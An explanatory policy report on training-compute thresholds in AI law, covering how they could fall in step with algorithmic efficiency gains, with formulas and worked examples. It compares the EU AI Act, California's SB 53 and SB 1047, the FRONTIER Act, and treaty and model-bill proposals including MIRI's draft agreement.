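# Lowering AI compute thresholds on a schedule tied to measured algorithmic progress

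## What is a training-compute threshold, and why might it have to fall?

A training-compute threshold is an amount of computation above which a law or an international agreement places extra duties on whoever trains an AI model or, under some proposals, forbids the training. Legislators mostly write the threshold as a fixed number. But training methods keep improving, so a model of given ability takes less computation to train each year, and models of the kind the legislators had in mind can end up below the threshold. One remedy is to lower the threshold by rule, either on a timetable fixed in advance or in step with measured progress.

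### Counting operations

Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP. One FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. Chip makers rate their products in operations per second, so it is easy to mistake training compute for a speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, compares it to the distance a car has travelled. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100, a common AI chip, which performs up to 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at that rate. Reaching 10^25 FLOP would take roughly a thousand such chips a full year at top speed, which real training runs do not sustain.

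*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* puts 10^26 FLOP at roughly five times the training compute of GPT-4, the OpenAI model behind ChatGPT's paid version in 2023. By that estimate, GPT-4 used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that the computing for a 10^25 FLOP run cost about $7 million and for a 10^26 FLOP run about $70 million. Those figures cover only the final training run and exclude staff and experiments.

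People disagree about what to count toward the total. Developers first pretrain a model on a huge body of text, then train it further in later stages. One of these is reinforcement learning, which teaches the model skills such as solving science problems and writing code (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining, partly because fine-tuning at the time usually used only around 1% as much compute. The EU's AI Act counts the cumulative total, including fine-tuning and synthetic data generation. This choice matters more as the later stages use more compute.

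### What crossing the line does

The two main thresholds are 10^25 and 10^26 floating-point operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above 10^25 poses "systemic risk", and its provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report to the US government on models above 10^26. President Trump revoked the order, but California's SB 53 uses the same threshold. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) surveys the frontier-AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, which centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

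Some proposals, including plans for international treaties, would add a higher threshold above which nobody may develop or deploy a model, with narrow exceptions such as work inside a multinational safety consortium. If a reporting threshold is outdated and too high, the government misses some information, but if a ban threshold is too high, a developer can lawfully build the kind of model the ban is meant to prevent.

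Heim and Koessler support using compute as the trigger because developers can estimate it before training starts, and outsiders such as cloud providers can check it without seeing how the model works. They also argue that a compute threshold is hard to evade, since for a given architecture and training algorithm, less compute means a worse model. They acknowledge that compute is a crude proxy for danger. It correlates with prediction error, error with ability, and ability with risk, but each of these correlations is loose. They therefore think regulators should use a threshold as a first filter to decide where to look more closely.

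The argument about dodging holds only "for a given architecture and training algorithm". It is fair to assume that these stay fixed over a few months, but they don't over several years.

### The formula for a falling threshold

Algorithmic progress is improvement in training methods that lets a model reach the same ability with less training compute. It doesn't include cheaper chips, which lower the price of each operation but not the number of operations a model needs.

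Let A(t) stand for the efficiency of training methods t years after some starting date, relative to that date, so that A(0) = 1. If a year's research cuts the compute needed for a given result to a third, A(1) = 3. Effective compute is then

E = C × A(t)

where C is the training compute a developer actually uses. A run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP at a time when A = 3 has an effective compute of 1.5 × 10^26. It produces what 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP would have produced with the methods of the starting date. The idea resembles adjusting prices for inflation, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* draws that comparison: a law could set its line at, say, 10^25 FLOP of 2023-level effective compute, much as a contract might specify 2023 dollars.

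Now suppose legislators choose a threshold T0 on the starting date because they worry about the ability that T0 buys on that date. Since A(0) = 1, that ability corresponds to an effective compute of T0. At a later time t, a developer reaches it as soon as C × A(t) = T0. Solving for C gives the threshold that stays tied to the same ability:

T(t) = T0 / A(t)

If progress is steady, it has a constant halving time h, the time in which the training compute needed for a fixed level of ability falls by half. Then A(t) = 2^(t/h), and

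T(t) = T0 × 2^(−t/h)

A halving time of twelve months means efficiency doubles every year, while tripling every year means a halving time of about 7.6 months. The number of years a tenfold drop takes is the logarithm of 10 divided by the logarithm of the yearly factor. At 3× a year, the compute needed for the same result falls from 10^26 FLOP, the American threshold, to 10^25, the European one, in about 2.1 years. At 2× a year, it takes about 3.3 years.

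| Years after the start | Threshold at 2× a year (FLOP) | Threshold at 3× a year (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^26 |
| 1 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 5 | 3.1 × 10^24 | 4.1 × 10^23 |

A fixed threshold in effective compute is equivalent to a falling threshold in raw compute, and both require a value for A(t). That value depends on how researchers define "the same ability". They can hold prediction error or a test score constant, and the two methods may give different values. In 2024, Heim and Koessler advised regulators against using effective compute, largely because researchers had not agreed on how to measure it.

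The second formula also assumes that h is constant, which recent evidence gives reason to doubt. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examined 13 OpenAI models going back to GPT-3.5, using OpenAI's own record of how well each predicts a fixed sample of the company's code. The error measure, a logarithm, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, some seven times faster. Bigger training runs also reduce this error, so the figures do not measure A(t). Still, they make writing a constant halving time into a statute look risky. If efficiency doubles in each of two years and then quadruples in the third, A(3) is 16, and a threshold that began at 10^26 should fall to about 6 × 10^24. A schedule that halves the threshold every year would leave it at twice that.

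### Frontier models below 10^26

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on X that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including "ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities". Some used considerably less. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, reports that McCandlish also said outsiders had overestimated the compute behind Claude, and that much of the recent gain in ability came from better algorithms and not only from more compute. He expects that progress could speed up as AI takes over more of the algorithm research, even if training runs do not get much larger.

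The figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training, according to a follow-up from McCandlish that backslashN (2026) relays in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

The disclosure contradicts what people expected. In 2025 Anthropic told the writer Ethan Mollick that Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10^26 FLOP model but that future ones would be much bigger, according to a passage that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog. The drafters of the 2023 executive order had likewise set their threshold above every existing model to cover later ones. Heim and Koessler reported that training compute was growing about fourfold a year, and at that pace a run five times the size of GPT-4's was little more than a year away. Fixing the threshold at 10^26 FLOP was in effect a bet that models would keep gaining ability through larger training runs, and that bet has failed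 for most of this year's Claude models.

Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, guesses that Anthropic's larger Claude Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train and that methods available since then are about three times as efficient. Nesov finds it mildly reassuring that a developer would still need about 10^26 FLOP to match Fable 5.0. But if those guesses are right, a model of that class would now sit at about a 10^26 FLOP threshold, and further gains in efficiency would take it below.

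The post is good evidence that a fixed threshold of 10^26 FLOP now misses frontier models, but weaker evidence about how fast the threshold should have fallen. It gives only an upper limit on compute for most of the models, with no figure for any one of them, which is too little to calculate A(t). The starting point is also an extrapolation, because nobody had trained a 10^26 FLOP model with 2023 methods to show how capable it would have been.

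McCandlish concluded that a rule based only on 10^26 can miss highly capable models, and said that reliance on that number had already left a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside regulation. Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it backed SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. A tenfold cut between the October 2023 executive order and June 2026 works out to about 2.4× a year, whatever the reasoning behind it. Anthropic expects the lower threshold to affect it more than most rivals because it believes it trains more efficiently than they do, though it cannot see their data. Like the original threshold, the lower one starts going out of date as soon as it is set.

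### Why ability sets only an upper limit

The formula holds ability constant, but legislators mostly care about harm, and the same model can be more or less dangerous depending on the world around it. Heim and Koessler therefore argue that efficiency gains set only the upper limit on how fast a threshold needs to fall. Defenders may benefit from a capable model as much as attackers do, or more, for example in computer security. Institutions may learn to cope with models that once alarmed them. Regulators who set a low threshold out of caution may find that the models just above it are harmless. Any of these would justify lowering the threshold more slowly, and Heim and Koessler allow that it might stay the same or rise. They also worry that as training gets more efficient, smaller companies and academics can reach a given ability too, so a threshold that falls to track ability brings more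 of them under the rules.

The formula can be extended to include how much AI capability society can safely absorb. Let D(t) be the factor by which that amount, measured in effective compute, has grown since the starting date. The threshold that keeps risk constant is then T0 × D(t) / A(t). If efficiency triples every year and D grows by 50% a year, the threshold should halve every year instead of falling to a third. If D grows as fast as A, the threshold should not move, so the argument for lowering it requires A to grow faster than D.

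Some people instead want thresholds to rise with the frontier, for instance by staying at one tenth of the compute used in the largest training run to date.

Nobody has a good way to measure D. Heim and Koessler call risk estimates highly immature, so a regulator who slows the descent on these grounds is relying on judgement. D also doesn't have to grow. Heim and Koessler list the number of malicious actors and their ability and willingness to use AI among the things that could change, and these may go up as well as down. If attackers become more capable faster than defences improve, D drops below 1, and a threshold tied to risk has to fall faster than algorithmic progress alone would require. The upper limit therefore holds only where society is adapting at least as fast as the threats are growing.

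## How far do existing laws and bills provide for lowering the threshold?

No enacted law lowers its compute threshold automatically. Several allow an official to revise the number or advise a legislature on revising it, but this is a weaker arrangement because the old number stays in force until somebody decides to change it. An automatic cut takes effect on a set date unless somebody stops it. Prompt and well-informed officials might reach the same threshold either way. If officials are busy or divided, the threshold stays the same under a power to revise but keeps falling, perhaps too far, under automatic cuts.

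The EU, California, New York and Illinois all have laws that use training compute to identify the most capable models. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a July bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would add a federal law. The table compares the main clauses for updating the thresholds, including those in the revoked 2023 executive order, a vetoed California bill, and Anthropic's June 2026 proposal.

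| Law or proposal | Threshold (FLOP) | Who may change it | How often | Direction | Does anything change without a fresh decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order (2023, revoked 2025) | 10^26 | Secretary of Commerce | Regularly, at no set interval | Up or down | No |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | European Commission | When necessary | Up or down | No |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | 10^26 | Government Operations Agency, with a board's approval | Every year from 2027 | Up or down | Only the dollar figures, which follow inflation |
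| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Legislature, on the Department of Technology's advice | Advice every year from 2027 | Up or down | No |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026 text) | 10^26 | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Review at least every two years | Up only | No |
| Anthropic's proposal (June 2026) | 10^25 | Reviewed by a government agency | At least every year | Up or down | Only the revenue figure, which follows inflation |

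### The executive order and the EU AI Act

President Biden's October 2023 order set a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP as a stopgap until the Secretary of Commerce defined which models developers must report. The Secretary also had to keep that definition up to date. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the stopgap was replaced. Three state laws now use the same figure. In the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, an August 2026 comparison of these laws, Michelle Lopes Maldonado argues that the figure never had a strong technical basis.

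Article 51(3) of the EU's AI Act grants the broadest power now in force to lower a compute threshold. The European Commission can amend the 10^25 figure through a delegated act, which it adopts itself but which the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block. The article lists algorithmic improvements and hardware efficiency as reasons for an amendment, so the Commission could lower the threshold because training has become more efficient, without new legislation. But the article contains no method for measuring efficiency and no formula for converting a measurement into a new threshold, so the Commission would have to devise both.

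Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that experts and EU governments had urged an update to the threshold and that the Commission had not committed to one. At the end of August, a few weeks after the rules for these models became enforceable, Maldonado still gave the threshold as 10^25.

An update could also raise the threshold. Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass 10^25 within months. Maldonado cites projections from the research group Epoch AI of roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, and objects that a threshold meant for a handful of systems would then cover a couple of hundred. Both describe a threshold that covers too many models, which is an argument for raising it. Such projections rest on estimates of compute, however, and McCandlish says outsiders overestimated Claude's.

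A regulator with the power to revise the threshold has reason to raise it if it wants to cover only the current leaders, and to lower it if it wants to cover every model above a fixed ability. The EU AI Act leans toward covering the current leaders. It defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and a developer whose model was trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations can rebut the presumption of systemic risk by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones.

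The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities are equivalent to those of models above it. An outdated threshold is therefore less harmful in the EU than in a jurisdiction where compute alone determines which models the law covers.

### California's vetoed bill

California came closest to requiring yearly updates to compute thresholds with SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), an archived copy of the bill, sets thresholds of 10^26 FLOP for training a model and 3 × 10^25 FLOP for fine-tuning one that the bill already covers. The state's Government Operations Agency would have had to issue regulations updating both thresholds by 1 January 2027 and every year after that.

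In choosing the new figures, the agency had to consider how much compute had gone into models that were reasonably likely to cause critical harm, meaning mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. It also had to consider comparable federal thresholds and take input from academics, industry, the open-source community and government. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models then had to approve the regulations. If the agency missed the first deadline, the original figures stayed in force until it acted.

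The bill treated its cost threshold differently. To be covered, a newly trained model also had to cost more than $100 million to train at average cloud-computing prices. From 2026 that amount would have risen automatically every year with California's consumer price index, rounded to the nearest $100. The drafters could do this because a state department already published the index, while there was no official series for training efficiency.

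The cost condition would also have undone much of the effect of a lower compute threshold. If the agency had cut the threshold to 10^25 FLOP, a developer who trained a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP would have spent about $14 million by Heim and Koessler's 2024 cost estimates. That is far below the $100 million condition, so the bill would not have applied. Cloud prices might have raised the figure, but hardly sevenfold, and the agency had no power to lower the dollar amount. Better algorithms reduce both the FLOP and the money needed to reach a given ability, so a fixed cost condition excludes many of the models that a lower compute threshold is supposed to catch.

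### SB 53's yearly recommendation

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group whose June 2025 report became the basis for SB 53, a much narrower law. Its 10^26 FLOP threshold counts the original training run plus any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after, whether and how to update three definitions. The definition of "frontier model" contains the compute threshold, "frontier developer" covers anyone who trains such a model, and "large frontier developer" adds a revenue test of $500 million a year. The department sends its recommendations to the Legislature, which does not have to act on them.

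The department must weigh:

- comparable thresholds in international standards and federal rules, aligning with a federal definition as far as the purposes of SB 53 allow;
- input from academics, industry, the open-source community and government;
- how early a developer can tell whether the law will apply, ideally before training begins;
- how simple that is to work out;
- whether outsiders can verify the answer.

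The last three items on the list favour a plain FLOP figure. A figure that falls every year could still satisfy them if the state published it well before it took effect. A rule that adjusted each model's compute for its developer's efficiency would fit them poorly, because outsiders cannot see the training methods. The list does not include algorithmic progress, which is covered only by a general instruction that the definitions reflect "technological developments".

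That instruction is meant to keep "frontier model" covering models at the frontier of AI development, which is different from covering all models above a fixed level of ability. If the leading models in 2028 take 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, and a developer can match the best model of 2026 with 10^25, the department could keep the threshold at 10^26 and still comply with the instruction, even if the 10^25 FLOP model is as dangerous as its 2026 equivalent was. But if leading models take less than 10^26, as McCandlish reports of most Claude models this year, the same instruction supports lowering the threshold.

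In AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the Legislature finds that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

An earlier draft of SB 53 relied less on new legislation because it let the Attorney General update the definition of a "large developer" by regulation. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described this power as a way to keep the bill responsive to technological advances. The committee's analysis of the September 2025 version, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists the removal of that power among several changes that the bill's backers made to answer opponents. They replaced it with a yearly report in which the Department of Technology can recommend changes to the law's coverage but not make them. The same round of changes raised the revenue test from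 $100 million to $500 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits that would have begun in 2030.

California's timetable is slow compared with algorithmic progress. The California Department of Technology said it would review only public input that arrived before 1 June 2026, six months before McCandlish disclosed how little compute most Claude models had taken. The department can still consider that disclosure as recent evidence, but the public comments could not address it. If the Legislature passes an ordinary bill in 2027, the new threshold would take effect on 1 January 2028. If efficiency triples each year, a threshold that was right on the day of the recommendation would be three times too high by then.

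Under SB 53, the state may also get the least information about incidents involving the models that a lower threshold would add. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains that the law is meant to produce information about AI risks for later policy. But developers have to report critical safety incidents only when they involve frontier models. For models at or below 10^26 FLOP, SB 53 only encourages them to report, according to the Assembly committee's analysis.

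### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act originally combined a similar training threshold with a condition that the compute cost at least $100 million. It also covered distilled models, which are trained on the outputs of a larger model. According to the Center for Data Innovation, amendments in March 2026 replaced both provisions with California's wording. The cost condition would therefore no longer limit the effect of lowering the FLOP threshold later, but the law has lost a direct way to cover some cheap but capable models.

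Illinois adopted the same 10^26 figure in SB 315. According to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), that law gives no agency explicit power to make rules. A new threshold would therefore appear to need a new statute. New York's Department of Financial Services has some rulemaking power, which Bullock discusses as a possible way to strengthen the state's transparency requirements. But power to specify what developers must publish does not necessarily include power to change which models the law covers.

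### A federal threshold that can only rise

According to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill with four other members on 23 July 2026. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who "may by regulation increase" the bill's 10^26 threshold. The Under Secretary could also increase the revenue and spending thresholds that determine which developers have heavier duties. At least every two years, the Under Secretary would have to consider whether to raise the thresholds and publish the reasons for the decision. Any new threshold could take effect no sooner than 180 days after final publication.

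The bill contains no power to lower the threshold. The omission seems deliberate, since the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) also refers to authority to "increase" the thresholds. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a LessWrong post, interprets the provision the same way.

The one-way power is hard to reconcile with its criteria. The Under Secretary must set each threshold at the level that best covers the models and developers presenting catastrophic risk and leaves out the rest, taking into account advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency, the cost of developing models, inflation and the effect on regulated companies. If algorithmic progress meant that dangerous models needed only 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the criteria would call for a threshold of about that size, but the Under Secretary could do no more than leave the existing threshold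 in place.

One argument for letting an agency raise the threshold but not lower it is that the agency could then relieve companies of duties, while only elected legislators could extend those duties to companies that Congress left out. However, algorithms keep improving even if Congress does not act. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, then two years after enactment a developer could use 10^26 FLOP to train a model that would have needed 9 × 10^26 FLOP at the start, without crossing the threshold.

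If the bill passes, states might not be able to lower their own thresholds. Trahan's summary says the bill would bar them from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers on catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, and it names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the kind of statute the clause targets. A state that lowered its threshold after the bill passed would impose duties on more models and could expect a legal challenge. Even without that clause, California's Department of Technology would have to weigh its duty to align with a federal definition.

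These provisions come from the July text of the bill, which Trahan revised in November. There are now two other federal proposals, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. None of the three proposals is law.

### California's November review and Anthropic's proposal

In November 2026 Newsom released *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report by the Government Operations Agency. McCandlish says it found that the 10^26 threshold had left the Hugging Face incident out of scope. If so, a state agency has documented a concrete reason to revisit the threshold, about six weeks before the Department of Technology's first recommendation is due.

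*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists headline recommendations that include baseline standards for all AI companies, independent testing throughout training and deployment, and wider incident reporting. The state would also gain authority to order an emergency shutdown and to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor. None of these is a new compute threshold. Standards that applied to every AI company would make the existing threshold matter less, because some duties would no longer begin at 10^26 FLOP.

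In its June framework, Anthropic (2026) recommends a lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but only for developers that also earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The lower threshold would therefore mostly add models from companies that are already large. A government agency would review these criteria at least once a year, with safeguards against overly broad discretion.

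Like SB 1047, the framework adjusts its monetary figure (here, revenue) for inflation but not its FLOP figure. Anthropic acknowledges that the FLOP needed to train dangerous models may fall. It suggests introducing a capability-based threshold over time, but sets out no schedule of lower compute figures.

### Whether any enacted law has an automatic index

The laws in California, the EU, New York and Illinois do not appear to lower their thresholds automatically. The evidence is strongest for California, where the updating section of SB 53 provides only for advice to the Legislature. In the EU, the threshold changes only if the Commission adopts a delegated act. The evidence for New York and Illinois is less direct because it comes from accounts of the two laws, which describe a fixed figure in the same wording as California's and mention no formula for changing it.

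Maldonado's comparison adds some support to the view that no threshold is yet indexed to algorithmic progress. It calls on Congress to have a federal centre develop a "dynamic definition" of frontier models and update it regularly. An existing index would have been the obvious precedent to cite, but the nearest examples the comparison offers are the Commission's power to amend and California's yearly reassessment.

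Proposals that give an agency more freedom still require it to make a new decision for each change. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot measure on file with the state's Attorney General, has several tests, one of which is training above 10^26 FLOP "or the adjusted threshold set by Commission regulation". Thresholds that fall without such a decision appear in treaty drafts and campaign proposals.

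## Who has proposed thresholds that fall by design?

Writers worried about AI have been calling for falling thresholds since at least March 2023, in articles, treaty drafts and model bills. None of the main proposals gives a rate, such as halving every year. Most specify only that the threshold should fall, sometimes with a procedure for deciding on each cut, so it would stay the same until somebody acted. Two suggest tying it to measured algorithmic progress, but neither includes a formula. The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that wants to halt work on superintelligence. The proposal would restrict research into better algorithms to reduce the need to lower the threshold.

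### Early calls for a falling ceiling

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, brought the idea to a wide audience in a TIME magazine article, *The Open Letter on AI Doesn't Go Far Enough* (2023), which also circulates as *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*. He was responding to a March 2023 open letter that asked for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Yudkowsky argues that governments should instead shut down all large training runs indefinitely. He also asks them to set a ceiling on training compute, with no exceptions for governments or militaries, and "move it downward over the coming years" to make up for more efficient algorithms.

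The article doesn't specify a starting ceiling, how fast it should fall, or who would be in charge of lowering it. It does clearly state the purpose of lowering it, which is to keep the ceiling effective as algorithms improve.

*Urging an International AI Treaty*, an open letter to governments, asks for international compute thresholds "with a procedure to lower these over time". It leaves the procedure to the negotiators.

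Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted a treaty that includes a procedure for lowering compute thresholds. Wasil posted it on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, and *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) presents it as a template. Governments would ban AI systems above a "Moratorium Threshold" of 10^24 FLOP, roughly a twentieth of the estimated training compute of GPT-4. Developers of systems between that and a "Danger Threshold" of 10^21 FLOP would have to show that they follow safeguards such as risk assessments and outside audits.

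The treaty defines an "algorithmic improvement" as an advance that either reduces the compute, data, time or cost of developing advanced AI, or makes AI more capable. Such an advance would make the Danger Threshold out of date. For example, if a new method cuts the compute needed to train a system from 2 × 10^21 FLOP to about 7 × 10^20 FLOP, the next developer to train such a system no longer has to show any safeguards.

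However, none of the treaty's operative articles uses the defined term, so an algorithmic improvement does not trigger a cut. Governments would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the Moratorium Threshold and could discuss the Danger Threshold there too. An international agency, still to be negotiated, would later adjust both. The drafters acknowledge that dangerous systems will take less compute over time, but the treaty does not tie cuts to an index or oblige the governments or the agency to make a cut of any particular size.

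The definition would also be a poor basis for an index. Under it, a method that halves the data a model needs without changing the compute counts as an improvement, but such a method is no reason to move a threshold measured in FLOP.

If algorithmic efficiency improved 3× a year, a system that needed 10^24 FLOP when the treaty took effect would need less than 10^21 about 6.3 years later. Unless the two thresholds had been revised by then, a developer could build it without meeting even the lighter duties.

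### A basket of benchmarks

*The 0.2 OOMs/year target* (Nardo, 2023), published the day after Yudkowsky's article, proposed a limit that rises. An OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten. The compute used in training runs would grow by less than 0.2 OOMs, or about 58%, a year between 2020 and 2050. Nardo modelled the target on the 2°C limit in climate policy.

In the comments, one reader suggested limiting ability instead, by allowing average scores on a basket of leading benchmarks to rise by only a set percentage each year. A reply suggested that the basket could serve as an index of algorithmic improvement, much as economists use the price of a basket of goods to measure inflation. The law would still limit training compute, but the index would determine how the limit moved. The benchmarks in the basket would change to reflect what people were using AI for.

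Such an index could turn even Nardo's rising target into a falling one. If efficiency triples each year and raw compute grows by 58%, effective compute grows almost fivefold. Holding the growth of effective compute to 58% would require cutting the limit on raw compute by about 47% every year.

The exchange contains no method for converting higher test scores into compute savings. Scores also rise when developers use more compute, so whoever ran the index would have to separate that effect from algorithmic progress. The reader who suggested the basket soon noticed that developers would also have a reason to move into areas it doesn't cover. The proposed fix was to test existing large language models on each new area and make their scores the starting point for the limit there. That might work if the testers noticed new areas quickly, but developers would usually know about them first.

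Another proposal, posted on LessWrong, includes an explicit schedule for raising its two thresholds. They would rise slightly every day, to avoid a sudden jump in capabilities at the end of a pause. They would fall only if researchers discovered something that made training more efficient and an international board of experts voted for a cut. Because the increases are automatic, the thresholds would keep rising if the board deadlocked.

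### A model bill and an expert panel

In April 2024 the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, released a model bill for Congress, announced in *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2024) went through it section by section in *RTFB*. A new federal agency would sort AI systems into tiers. "Initially", a system would be of low concern if its final training run took less than 10^24 FLOP, and of at least medium concern otherwise. Developers of medium-concern systems would register their training plans and test the systems every month. If a system scored 80% on any one of certain benchmarks, it would become high-concern, and its developer would have to stop training and apply for permits.

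The bill would let the head of the agency change its technical thresholds by regulation, for reasons that include improvements in algorithmic efficiency. By 1 September each year, the agency would also have to review the thresholds for high-concern systems and correct any that had become inadequate.

Several clauses of the model bill would make stricter thresholds hard to overturn. A court could set aside a rule that tightened a definition only on clear and convincing evidence that setting it aside posed no major security risk, or that the agency had exceeded its authority. When Congress rejects a regulation, the agency normally cannot issue another that is substantially the same. Under the bill, a new rule would count as different if it changed one important threshold by at least 20%. If Congress rejected a cut to 5 × 10^23 FLOP, the agency could issue a new rule cutting the threshold to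 4 × 10^23.

The FRONTIER Act would let its agency only raise the compute threshold, while the model bill leans toward lowering it. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, called the model bill the most authoritarian technology bill of his policy career. Mowshowitz thinks the bill is serious and well drafted, but he considers 10^24 too low and would delete the 20% clause. He also wants the yearly review to cover whether each threshold is still necessary, as well as whether it is adequate. Because the bill sets no rate or index for changing the thresholds, its agency could lower them as fast as algorithms improved or leave them unchanged after each review.

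A year later the group dropped this approach. The successor bill from the Center for AI Policy (2025) exempts developers who spend less than $1 billion on training. At the prices Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024, this sum buys about 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP, over a thousand times the earlier figure. A fixed sum buys more operations as chips get cheaper, so this threshold would rise in FLOP terms.

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, come closer to proposing an index. They propose a "Compute Pause Button", controls on chips and access to them that would let governments stop training runs above a compute threshold. They expect better algorithms to soon make any fixed threshold obsolete. Their simplest remedy is to convene an expert panel regularly and give regulators the power to revise the threshold quickly, as the European Commission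 can.

They also consider how the panel would choose a new threshold. They reject test results as the main trigger for a pause because tests cannot rule out dangers nobody has thought of. But they would use a broad set of tests to adjust the compute threshold, lowering it whenever a model reached a given level of performance with less compute than the previous best, rather than on fixed dates. They leave open which tests to use and how large a safety margin to allow for the tests' errors.

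Such a rule depends on knowing how much compute the more efficient model took. A panel that relied on voluntary disclosures like Anthropic's could tell that the threshold was too high, but not by how much.

### MIRI's draft agreement

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote MIRI's draft. The United States and China would lead a coalition to prevent anyone from building superintelligence until it could be done safely, possibly decades from now. The limits on training are much lower than those in existing laws:

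| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Allowed with advance approval and monitoring |
| Below 10^22 FLOP | Allowed without approval or monitoring |
| Post-training above 10^23 FLOP, including any further training of models older than the agreement | Banned |

The ban would cover runs the size of those behind DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24 FLOP) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24 FLOP). A run of 10^24 FLOP would cost around a million dollars, according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. The lower threshold, 10^22 FLOP, is about what 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips can perform in a week, so hobbyists should not cross it by accident.

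Before a monitored run could start, the country hosting it would have to give the coalition's technical body the training code, the data and an estimate of the total compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and they would check that it used only methods on an approved list. The technical body could pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities. It could also exempt uses it considered safe, such as medical technology or self-driving cars, even above 10^24 FLOP.

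The separate limit on post-training covers existing models. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Developers have published the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of many of them, and nobody can recall those copies. The coalition could still prevent large modifications to them. Without this limit, a developer could take a model trained with 10^25 FLOP and add almost 10^24 FLOP of further training.

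All these numbers can change. The technical body's Director-General proposes revisions, and can put them into effect immediately if waiting would create a security risk. An immediate change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. The Council at first consists of the United States and China, and either could veto the change. After a sudden algorithmic advance, the Director-General could therefore lower the ban threshold from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP immediately, but it would return to 10^24 after thirty days if either government objected.

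The draft sets no rate for lowering thresholds and no index to tie them to. It would provide data for an index, though, because the technical body would see the code and finished models from runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. The body could observe how much algorithms were still improving despite the restrictions and propose new thresholds accordingly.

### Freezing efficiency instead of following it

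A threshold of T0 / A(t) falls only when A(t), the efficiency of training methods, rises, and MIRI's draft agreement is meant to stop that rise. It would prohibit research that advances toward superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify, and the list of approved methods would keep newly invented ones out of monitored training runs.

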